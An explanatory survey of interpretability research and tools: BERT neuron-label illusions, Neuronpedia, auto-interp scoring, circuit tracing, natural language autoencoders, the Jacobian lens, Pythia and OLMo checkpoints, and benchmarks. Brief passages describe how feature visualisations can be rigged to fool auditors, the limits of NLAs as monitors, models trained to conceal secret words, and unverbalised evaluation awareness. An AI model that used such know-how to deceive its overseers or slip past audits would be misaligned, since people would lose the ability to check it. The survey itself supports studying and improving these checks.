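In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested whether top examples reveal what a neuron represents. They ran BERT on about 625,000 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For each source, they took the ten sentences that produced the highest values in a chosen neuron in the final layer. Two people then looked for a pattern in each set of ten. They knew which source a set came from, but not whether it contained top examples or a random selection.

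Neuron 221 appeared to represent song titles in the Quora questions. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date, while those from the novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

| Type of set | Sets | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
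| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. The counts for the separate sources add up to 25, so this average probably comes from fewer than 25 neurons. The result for random directions is at least as important, because if a random mixture of neurons produces convincing patterns as often as a single neuron does, a convincing pattern is poor evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent a concept.

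Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction often come from one cluster and share a topic. Each source also occupies its own region, so the top sentences come from a different cluster in each source. Some consistent meanings did exist. For 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, depending on the source, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's value rose. The same held in all four sources for only 1.9% of pairs, though that is far more than chance would produce.

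The neurons in this study are single entries of BERT's final hidden vector. Because of superposition, there is little reason to expect each entry to represent one concept. Sparse latents may be more likely to do so, but the choice of text can still mislead researchers. Neuronpedia, for example, computed all its HeadVis data from one text collection.

### Feature visualisations that deceive

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a vision model can make its feature visualisations show almost anything. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. The team trained a small classifier E to output 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image produced by optimisation, which is easy because the two look very different. They then wired up a new unit A, with k a very large number:

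B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = ReLU(B + C)

For a photograph, E = 1, so the large negative term switches B off and A copies the feather unit. During optimisation, E = 0, so C is off and A copies the donut unit. Visualising A therefore produces a donut, although in photographs A responds only to feathers.

Geirhos and colleagues replaced every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 in this way and could make the visualisations show other units' images or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, which needs no classifier, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in one ResNet-50 layer look nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. A regulator therefore shouldn't rely on feature visualisations to audit a model that a company might have altered.

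Most researchers don't work with manipulated models, so the team also tested the ordinary InceptionV1. They compared the activations for photographs of a class with those for the optimised image of the same class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

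Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how the network processes natural images. Their test supports this for the last-layer units they examined, whose visualisations evidently activate the network along a different route than natural images do. The visualisations may still be useful, since they can show which class a unit prefers without showing how the network recognises that class in a photograph.

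They also prove that knowing which input produces the maximum activation reveals little about the response to other inputs unless one already knows a lot about the function. For example, f(x) = x and g(x) = x⁹ both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, but at x = 0.8, f gives 0.8 and g gives about 0.13. The proof limits what a visualisation can guarantee, but real neurons may be more predictable than the worst case.

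### Checking a guess from a picture

One response is to look beyond the strongest activations. Anthropic's *headvis*, the public code for HeadVis, divides passages into ten bands by activation strength and samples from each. This would reveal the dates in the song-title latent example. It wouldn't solve the problem with BERT, for which Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on several datasets.

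Geirhos and colleagues advise using feature visualisations to explore ideas, not to confirm them. Confirming an idea requires changing the input or the model, as Luger and colleagues did. They found a head whose top tokens were mostly places and people, but whose attention patterns made little sense. When they typed in new sentences, a country's name seemed to attend to things that didn't belong to the country. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of these sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

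The pattern was less clear in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a", which a view of the tokens alone could not show. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as this explanation predicted. With 51 other African countries, the median attention was 0.27, so the explanation accounts for the direction of the effect better than its size.

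Some researchers combine the two checks. In a project described by Neuronpedia, Stefan Heimersheim and a collaborator set single weights of a sparse transformer to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change. They then read examples from different ranges of effect size. They aim to write a short program that predicts when a weight matters, which is a much stricter test than finding a plausible label.

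### Which tools are still maintained

Lucid and PySvelte are no longer maintained. TensorFlow's *Lucid* (2018) repository is archived and has not changed since February 2023, and Lucid never supported TensorFlow 2. OpenAI used Lucid to make Microscope's images, so adding newer models to Microscope would probably require different software. Anthropic archived PySvelte in December 2021.

CircuitsVis has moved from Cooney's personal account to the organisation behind TransformerLens, which is still under active development. The CircuitsVis manual explains how to contribute new views. BertViz is still available, and its latest listed release is version 1.4.1. Anthropic doesn't maintain the public HeadVis code, and users have to write the code that connects it to a model. Neuronpedia's hosted version of HeadVis is easier to use and is now one of the site's core features.

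## Neuronpedia and the hosting of features and circuits

A released SAE is only a file of weights. To find out what one of its latents responds to, someone has to run the language model over a large sample of text, record where the latent fires and build a dashboard from the records. Neuronpedia does this for every latent in an SAE and publishes the results on its website. For one SAE with 262,144 latents on Gemma 3 27B, Neuronpedia used 238,145 chat prompts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens, which would take a data-centre GPU several hours to process.

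The site also runs many of the models, so visitors can test latents themselves. For example, latent 1430 in that SAE is labeled "URLs starting with `://www`", and a visitor can check the label by typing in an address without "www" to see whether the latent still fires. Visitors can search more than 50 million latents, either by the meaning of their labels or by entering a sentence to see which latents respond most strongly. They can also steer a model in the browser with a latent or their own vector.

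Neuronpedia gives every dashboard its own link, so a paper can link to the exact latent it discusses. All of these functions also work through an API, so a student with a laptop can run a steering experiment on Llama 3.3 70B without renting GPUs.

### From a game to a research host

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it grew into a role-playing game with pixel art and an item shop. Players wrote explanations of neurons, and language models scored the explanations. Lin hoped to use them to train a model that could explain neurons accurately. The game collected over 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so even without duplicates the explanations would have covered little more than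 a quarter of them.

In early 2024, under Joseph Bloom's direction, the project dropped the game and turned to serving researchers. It opened its API in March 2024 and released its code on 31 March 2025, along with more than 4 TB of data on 11 models. Anyone can now run a private copy with their own model and dictionaries.

By October 2026, Neuronpedia listed 40 models and more than 5 TB of data. Its *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million MLP neurons in 10 models, along with the attention heads in HeadVis. The models run on interp-engine, the team's vLLM-based tool.

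### Labels written by a language model

The 2025 release contained more than 50 million explanations, far too many for people to write. Language models wrote nearly all of them, a process known as automated interpretation or auto-interp. OpenAI introduced the standard version in 2023:

1. The software collects the passages on which a latent fires most strongly, with the activation at each token.
2. An explainer model reads them and writes a short label.
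3. A simulator model gets the label and some other passages, without the activations. It predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Suppose the real activations on five tokens are (0, 0, 8, 0, 2) and the simulator predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 0). The correlation is 0.97, although the prediction misses one of the two tokens on which the latent fired. Strong activations dominate the correlation, so a label can score highly without explaining the weak ones.

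Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to make a prediction for every token. Detection, the test Google DeepMind used for Gemma Scope 2, takes less because a model only has to use the label to sort whole passages. But detection doesn't measure whether the label identifies the right word. If a latent fires only on "the" in legal contracts, the label "legal contracts" still gets a perfect score. Fuzzing exposes this error by highlighting some tokens and asking the model whether the latent fired on them.

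The choice of test passages affects all of these scores. A label that is too narrow will pass if the passages where the latent fires come only from its strongest activations, and one that is too broad will pass if the passages where it doesn't fire are a random sample. For example, "French cities" would probably sort the passages correctly for a latent that fires only on "Paris", because few random passages mention Lyon. Harder counterexamples would expose the mistake, but someone has to find or write them. Even a good score is limited evidence, since dictionaries trained on random networks can get one too.

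Labels also depend on the explainer's instructions and input text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Lin and Chanin call many of these settings "vibes-based". For an OpenAI model trained only on Python code, the usual explainers returned labels such as "snippets of code". Lin and colleagues wrote new instructions for Python and got labels such as "for loop and its iterable". They also had to simplify the sample code, because its comments and names contained words that were not in the model's training data.

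To explain features, Neuronpedia mostly relies on outside models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, which are cheap enough to run on millions of latents. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned to explain its own features does so better than other models, including ones that are more capable.

Scoring a label takes more compute than writing it, and many labels have no score. The dashboard for latent 1430, for example, shows "No Scores". These labels are good enough for finding candidates in a search, but a researcher who wants to base an argument on a latent should read its examples and test the latent on new text.

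### Tracing a circuit

An attribution graph describes the way many latents work together on a single prompt. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote circuit-tracer, a library for making these graphs, during a fellowship at Anthropic. Anthropic released the library on 29 May 2025. Neuronpedia hosts the interface, where visitors can enter a prompt and explore the resulting graph.

The best-known example is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "Austin". The model could have reached the answer by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have linked Dallas directly to Austin. To find out, the library does the following:

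1. **Record the run.** It runs the prompt and saves the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the input and output of every MLP.
2. **Replace the MLPs.** A transcoder from Gemma Scope predicts each MLP's output as a sum of latents. The library adds an error node for whatever the transcoder missed, so the replacement gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
3. **Freeze the attention.** The attention patterns and normalisation factors stay at their recorded values, which makes the direct effects between latents linear.
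4. **Compute the influences.** The direct influence of latent s on a later latent t is f_s (u_t · M d_s). Here f_s is the activation of s, d_s is its decoder direction, M is the fixed linear path between the two latents, and u_t is the encoder direction of t.
5. **Prune the graph.** It keeps the nodes and connections that contribute most to the answer.

If f_s = 3, d_s = (1, 2) and u_t = (0.5, 1), and M changes nothing, the influence is 3 × (0.5 + 2) = 7.5. One backward pass from t gives the influence of every earlier node on t.

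To prune a graph, the library takes the absolute values of the influences on each node and scales them to add up to 1. It then multiplies the values along each path. If a Texas latent supplies 0.5 of the influence on "Austin", and the token "Dallas" supplies 0.8 of the influence on that latent, the path from "Dallas" through the Texas latent contributes 0.4 of the influence on "Austin". The library might keep enough nodes to account for 80% of the total influence.

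The user then groups latents with similar meanings. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" activates latents for Texas, and "capital" activates latents that promote the names of capitals. Both groups feed into latents that promote "Austin", which supports the two-step explanation. Anthropic's earlier graph of this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model may use both routes at once.

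A graph is a hypothesis until someone changes the latents and checks the effect on the output. If the Texas step matters, replacing the Texas latents with California ones should change the answer to "Sacramento". Anthropic's researchers got this result in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the company's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) lists such interventions among the library's main uses.

### What the graph leaves out

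Because the attention patterns are frozen, the Dallas graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the last token, but not why an attention head attended to "Dallas". For the John-and-Mary prompt, choosing which name to attend to is the main part of the task, so a graph with frozen attention would miss the step researchers most want to understand.

Error nodes are another gap because they have no dashboards or labels. Since November 2025, Neuronpedia has shown two scores that measure the problem. The completeness score is the average share of each node's incoming influence that comes from latents or input tokens rather than errors, weighted by the node's importance. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that travels from the input tokens entirely through latents.

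Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* reports scores from Giuseppe Birardi's work on compact graphs for prompts about US capitals. Completeness was about 0.83 and replacement about 0.54, so nearly half of the influence on the answer ran outside the latents in Birardi's graphs, even though capitals are the showcase example for this method. The gap between the two scores is expected because errors enter at every step. If 83% of the influence survives each of three steps, about 57% survives all of them.

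The result also depends on the dictionary. For Gemma 2 2B, the interface lets users switch between Gemma Scope's transcoders and a set of cross-layer transcoders. A step that appears with both is less likely to be an artefact of one dictionary. Neither graph shows inactive latents, although their inactivity may partly explain the model's answer.

In April 2026, Neuronpedia added a method from OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, that covers attention. It replaces attention layers with a sparse dictionary called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), so the graph has latents for attention as well as for MLPs. It also breaks down the reason for attending to a position. An attention score is the product of a query q and a key k. If each is a sum of contributions from latents, the score splits into pairs:

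q · k = (Σᵢ qᵢ) · (Σⱼ kⱼ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · kⱼ

The interface lists the pairs that contributed most. In the Dallas prompt, one such pair might be a latent for "needs a state" at the last token and a latent for Texas at "Dallas". Lin and colleagues show a new version of the Dallas graph with these nodes, but the site launched the method only for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model.

### Natural language autoencoders

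Anthropic released natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on 7 May 2026, with a public version on Neuronpedia. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation and describes it in English. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, and training rewards the pair for a small error:

L = ‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

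Here h is the activation, AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) first trained both models on text summaries because an untrained verbalizer wrote nonsense. After full training on three Claude models, reconstructions from the descriptions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

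An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The method's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

However, the loss doesn't require descriptions to be true, and many contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend checking conclusions by other means.

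Neuronpedia hosts NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. By default, a user can make 120 API requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take more than five hours.

Results on open models are mixed. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested one released NLA by using its reconstructor as a judge. The reconstructor ranked true descriptions above descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but above descriptions with one claim changed to a false one only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the second result is hard to distinguish from guessing. The false claims were about the conversation itself and could be checked by reading it, so claims about the model's hidden reasoning are probably even harder to judge.

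Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, got more encouraging results with NLAs they trained for Qwen3-8B. Qwen identified an essay writer's native language more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the essay itself. Longer training continued to improve reconstruction but made the NLAs worse at some tests, including one on the methods behind mathematical answers. A short final stage that penalised false claims made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, report largely positive results on four models, including the recovery of secret words that researchers had trained models to conceal.

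Lin and Chanin also gave the verbalizer the decoder directions of SAE latents. It sometimes produced a reasonable label, which could make auto-interp cheaper, but they say they don't know why this works. They tried scoring existing labels with NLAs too. Turning a label into a vector with the reconstructor and comparing that vector with the latent's direction worked poorly. Comparing the label's text with the verbalizer's description worked somewhat better.

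### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published on 6 July 2026, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text. Where the logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to the activation, the Jacobian lens first multiplies the activation by a matrix that approximates the effect of the remaining layers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, give the definition:

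J_ℓ = average of Σ ∂h_L,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, summed over positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The derivative measures how a small change at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer L at position t′, and the average runs over positions in many ordinary texts. In Neuronpedia's example, someone asks Qwen how many legs the web-spinning animal has. The lens ranks "spiders" first, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

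Each model needs its own matrices, but fitting them takes much less compute than training an NLA. Within four days of the launch, Neuronpedia had added ten more models and offered ready-made lenses for 36. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, the reviewer notes that fitting with ten texts works almost as well as with the thousand used in the original study.

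The reviewer reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, but the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. The weaker model or a mistake in the replication could explain this. The lens had also done worse than the logit lens on GPT-2. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether the lens could predict when a model would produce a marker showing that it recognised a test. Anthropic's way of reading the lens had a median AUC of 0.531, where 0.5 is chance. A longer list of relevant words raised this to 0.717, so the choice of words may partly explain a poor result.

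The lens also works mainly with single tokens, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, so it may miss an idea that takes several tokens to express. In October 2026, Neuronpedia announced an improved version, the J++-lens, which averages separately over groups of similar activations and then combines the results. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that it improved their weight-based search for hidden behaviours in all 12 test settings.

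### One small team's choices

Neuronpedia can make a new method available to many researchers within days, but its team can't do this for every paper. Lin wrote in 2025 that collaborations didn't scale well because they depended on the team's engineering time. Outsiders can contribute code, SAEs, NLAs and lenses, which helps with coverage, but the team expected to keep doing most of the work on new collaborations in the near term.

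Five of the nine featured releases on Neuronpedia's October 2026 home page come from Anthropic or its fellows, and two come from Google DeepMind. Anthropic is also one of Neuronpedia's supporters. Both companies publish many methods and supply code or trained models that are ready to host, so the imbalance isn't evidence of favouritism. It does mean that an equally good method from a smaller group may be much harder to try.

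Users of a shared host also inherit its defaults. Neuronpedia's Jacobian lens for Gemma came from the base model, which could mislead someone who studied the chat version without noticing the difference. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of how AI agents yield to a majority, used the site's lenses for Qwen and Llama but fitted a new one for the chat version of Gemma.

Labels can also change. In 2025, Neuronpedia rewrote many of its Gemma Scope labels with a newer explainer, so a latent may no longer have the label quoted in an older paper. Authors should record the latent's number, the label, the explainer and the date. For a circuit, they can download the graph with its labels from the site.

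## Open models released with checkpoints and training data

Sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs describe a model at the end of training. Researchers can't tell from the final weights alone when a mechanism formed, which training text caused it, or whether another random seed would have produced it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) similarly describes open-weight models as only the final products of a long development process.

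A few open models come with training checkpoints and data as well as final weights. Researchers can use Pythia's checkpoints to find when a mechanism formed. They need the training data in its original order to find the text responsible, and both Pythia and OLMo provide this. PolyPythias repeats Pythia's training with other random seeds.

### Pythia

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released models with 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Every training step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and every run lasted 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens.

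Each of the 16 models has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 saved every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 on. The full set for the 12B model takes up about 3.7 TB at two bytes per parameter.

Within each version of the suite, all the models train on the same data in the same order. By step 2,000, the 160M and 1B models have trained on the same two million sequences, so a difference between them can't come from the text. Researchers can also look up what a model trained on between two checkpoints. For example, if a head appears between steps 1,000 and 2,000, they can look up the 1,024,000 sequences used in those steps.

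Because the data order is fixed, researchers can also repeat part of the training with a single change. Biderman and colleagues resumed training from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end, using the same text but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. They did this for four model sizes, and all four became less likely to choose the stereotyped pronoun on a test of occupational stereotypes. Training on a different dataset would have changed many other things at the same time.

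Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart for some purposes. Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns (after "A B … A" they predict "B"), typically form after 2 to 5 billion tokens. In Pythia, that is roughly steps 950 to 2,400, and only two checkpoints fall in this range. Researchers who need more detail have to rerun that part of training themselves.

### PolyPythias

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine training runs at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters, which makes ten per size with the originals. The new seeds change both the starting weights and the order of the data. Each run has the usual 154 checkpoints, or about 7,000 in total.

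To measure how often two runs of the same size give the same answer to multiple-choice questions, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which the runs agree, and c is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. With four equally common answers, c is 0.25, so a κ of 0.5 means the runs agree on 62.5% of questions. Accuracy was much more consistent across runs. The only two outliers were 410M runs whose loss had spiked during training.

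Some internal mechanisms also form at similar points in training across seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token emerged at roughly the same checkpoints in every Pythia-14M seed. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four seeds of another small model and finds very similar large-scale structure, with some unexplained differences.

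### OLMo and the stages after pretraining

Pythia covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The OLMo series, from the nonprofit Ai2, also covers the post-training used to make chat models. The first release, *OLMo* (2024), included 1B and 7B models, more than 500 checkpoints, the full training corpus and tools for finding which data a model was trained on at each step. *Olmo 3* (2025) provides data, code and checkpoints for every training stage of its 7B and 32B models, and other groups have trained SAEs on both sizes.

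Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. OLMo 3 then uses direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Researchers can compare checkpoints from each stage to find out which stage changed a mechanism. *Represented but misread* (2026) tracks OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 through post-training and concludes that it changes how models read out information they represent. One version of OLMo 3 7B goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which helps separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of fine-tuning.

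### Models built to be simple

Some researchers train models specifically to be easy to analyse. Attention-only transformers have no MLPs. If a one-layer model of this kind also has no normalisation, its logits at position i are a plain sum:

zᵢ = W_U xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_U W_OVʰ xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the embedding at position j, Aʰ is the attention pattern of head h, and W_OVʰ determines what the head copies. Multiplying the matrices gives a table for each head of which next tokens become more likely when the head attends to a given token. An induction head needs a second layer, because a head in the first layer must record at each position which token came before it. Anthropic researchers worked out this mechanism in two-layer attention-only models in 2021.

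TinyStories is a 2023 dataset from Microsoft researchers, made up of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using words a small child would know. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters can learn to write coherent stories from it, so researchers can study fluent text generation in a network small enough to examine closely.

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each unit has few connections. The circuits for a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with similar loss, and removing them severely damaged performance on those tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense Pythia-70M.

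A sparse model may solve a task differently from a dense one, so its circuit doesn't necessarily explain the dense models people use. OpenAI proposes training the sparse model together with "bridges", linear maps that convert activations between it and an existing dense model. The sparse model and bridges are trained so that a network combining layers from both models still predicts text well.

### Following a circuit through training

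In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested whether a circuit found at the end of training also describes earlier checkpoints and other model sizes. They used Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters and four simple tasks, including the John-and-Mary task. At each checkpoint, they used gradients to score the model's internal connections, then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

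Attention heads that copy the correct name to the output, known as name movers, appeared after 2 to 8 billion training tokens across model sizes. Individual heads later changed roles. One head in the 160M model became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion, but the model could still do the task because other heads took over.

Tigges and colleagues then measured how much of the model's behaviour depended on each step of the final algorithm. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly determine the name. They stayed stable through training and were high in larger models too. However, the team ran this test only at checkpoints where all parts of the circuit had appeared, so it couldn't detect a different mechanism that came earlier.

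*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports such a mechanism. At step 2,000, Pythia 160M favors the correct name on only 31.7% of prompts, worse than guessing, even though its general text prediction is improving. The same dip occurred in all nine PolyPythias runs tested, with an average low of 27.7%, so it is not specific to one seed.

For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the early model prefers "John". Some heads already copy the repeated name, but the head that later suppresses it has barely started to work. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John" with activations from a prompt that had a new name there:

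| Pythia 160M | Logit difference before patch | After patch |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.75 | +0.20 |
| End of training | +3.79 | −0.33 |

The information at that position therefore hurts the early model but helps the finished one. Random vectors of the same length gave almost the same results, which shows that the effect comes from removing the original information. Copying the finished suppression head's weights into the early checkpoint produced 35% to 68% of the improvement seen by the end of training, depending on model size, so other parts of the network must account for the rest.

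### Tracing induction heads to training text

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training samples that help induction heads to form. They estimated the influence of each sample z as:

I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

L(z) is the model's loss on the sample, and f measures how strongly the head performs induction. The gradients cover only that head's weights, and H is a matrix that describes how the loss curves. Suppose H is the identity, ∇L = (−2, 1) and ∇f = (3, 1). The influence is then −(−6 + 1) = 5. Training on the sample moves the weights in the direction −∇L = (2, −1), which raises f. A positive score therefore means that training on the sample should strengthen the head's induction.

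To test these estimates, Chen and colleagues retrained Pythia models of 14M, 31M, 70M and 160M parameters through the period in which the heads form. They kept the original data order and settings, but either ignored the gradients from high-scoring samples (at most 10% of the data) or repeated those samples. Ignoring the gradients made the heads form later, and repeating the samples made them form sooner. Ignoring or repeating random samples had almost no effect.

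Many high-scoring samples were repetitive XML, LaTeX or code, and one was a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". Adding or removing such samples changed how fast the induction heads formed, but the models eventually reached similar induction scores either way, and the heads still developed when the team masked 95% of the data.

The models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads. Chen and colleagues present this as causal evidence that the heads support that ability, though they acknowledge possible confounders. For example, repetitive text may also train other parts of the network that help with copying. They also applied the scoring method to OLMo 2 models with 1B and 7B parameters, but retraining those was too expensive, so the causal evidence only covers models of up to 160M parameters.

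### Whether the findings carry over

The strongest evidence that findings carry over concerns basic mechanisms. Tigges and colleagues found similar algorithms in models of 160M to 2.8B parameters, and Dahiya and Blondin saw related reversals in OLMo and two separately trained GPT-2 models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tests whether induction depends on previous-token heads in three models, one of which, OLMoE, is a mixture of experts. The figures are accuracy on artificial repeated sequences:

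| Model | Before | Previous-token heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

Only the Pythia result is clear. In OLMo, removing random heads changed accuracy more than removing the previous-token heads did, and in OLMoE, removing random heads eliminated most of the ability.

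There are also good reasons to expect differences. Pythia computes attention and the MLP in parallel:

x″ = x + Attention(Norm(x)) + MLP(Norm(x))

A Pythia MLP therefore can't use the output of attention in the same layer, whereas an MLP in GPT-2 or Llama can. A circuit that relies on the MLP using that output would need an extra layer in Pythia.

Some effects appear only in larger models. In Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, Biderman and colleagues found that after about 65,000 training steps, accuracy on some tasks began to depend on how often the relevant terms had appeared in the training data. The effect was largely absent from smaller models. PolyPythias stops at 410 million parameters, so it can't show how such an effect varies between seeds. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which models acquire skills, leaves out Pythia models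 below 410 million parameters because they performed too poorly.

Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) announces five models of 275M to 2.7B parameters, with 1,707 checkpoints. Ai2 notes that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and has a context window of only 2,048 tokens, compared with 64,000 for Olmicro. Training the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on one eight-GPU machine, so a university group could retrain it with altered data. However, 80% of Olmicro's layers are recurrent and have no ordinary attention patterns, so methods for studying attention heads apply only to the other 20%.

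K2 Horizon, from an institute at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, extends open training data to much larger models. In *K2 Horizon*, Cornelißen (2026) noted that the promised data was missing at the September launch. In *K2-Horizon*, Xing (2026) describes the full release in November, which includes six models of 0.9B to 375B parameters, with pretraining data and checkpoints from every stage. Four of the models share a 22-trillion-token corpus and a training recipe, which allows comparisons across sizes like those with Pythia.

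Models with open training data still lag far behind the best open-weight models. In *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a November 2026 comparison of open-weight models by the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46 on the firm's Intelligence Index and the largest K2 Horizon model scores 18. Size explains only part of the gap. Qwen3.8 27B, whose training data isn't public, scores 20 with less than a tenth as many parameters as that K2 Horizon model, although the two use similar numbers of parameters per token. The firm's *Openness Index* ranks Olmo 3, Apertus and the older K2-V2 joint first but lists no current intelligence score for them.

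Pythia and OLMo are reasonable places to start studying basic mechanisms such as induction, and a researcher can then check the result in a current open-weight model. Behaviour that appears only in the strongest models is harder to study this way, because researchers can examine it in Kimi's final weights but can't trace it back to the training data.

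## Benchmarks for comparing interpretability methods

Nobody knows the true mechanism of an ordinary trained language model, so benchmark designers can't grade an interpretability method by comparing its answer with that mechanism. Some instead build models whose mechanisms they already know. Others test whether changing the part of a model that the method identifies changes the output as predicted, or whether the method works well for a practical task such as steering.

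### Models with a known mechanism

*Tracr* (2023) introduced the compiler that produced the tiny test models Miller and colleagues used to compare ablations. Researchers know the correct circuit of such a model in advance, but according to the paper, Tracr will probably never compile a full language model.

Compiled models also differ greatly from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero and that it has no superposition. A circuit-finding method tuned on such models could fail on a normal one. The team therefore used gradient descent to train 86 transformers that each contain a known circuit. Eighty-five of the circuits come from Tracr programs, and the other is a simplified version of the John-and-Mary circuit.

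The designer first assigns each step of the program to a component, such as an attention head. During training, the software patches a step of the program with its value from another input, does the same to the matching component, and penalises the transformer if the two outputs differ. An earlier form of this training patched only the assigned components, so other components could affect the output undetected. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and component A is assigned to compute 3x. Components B and C should do nothing, but B adds x to the output and C subtracts it. Every test that patches A succeeds because B and C cancel out. But if x is 1 and someone patches B with its value from a run where x is 4, the output rises from 5 to 8.

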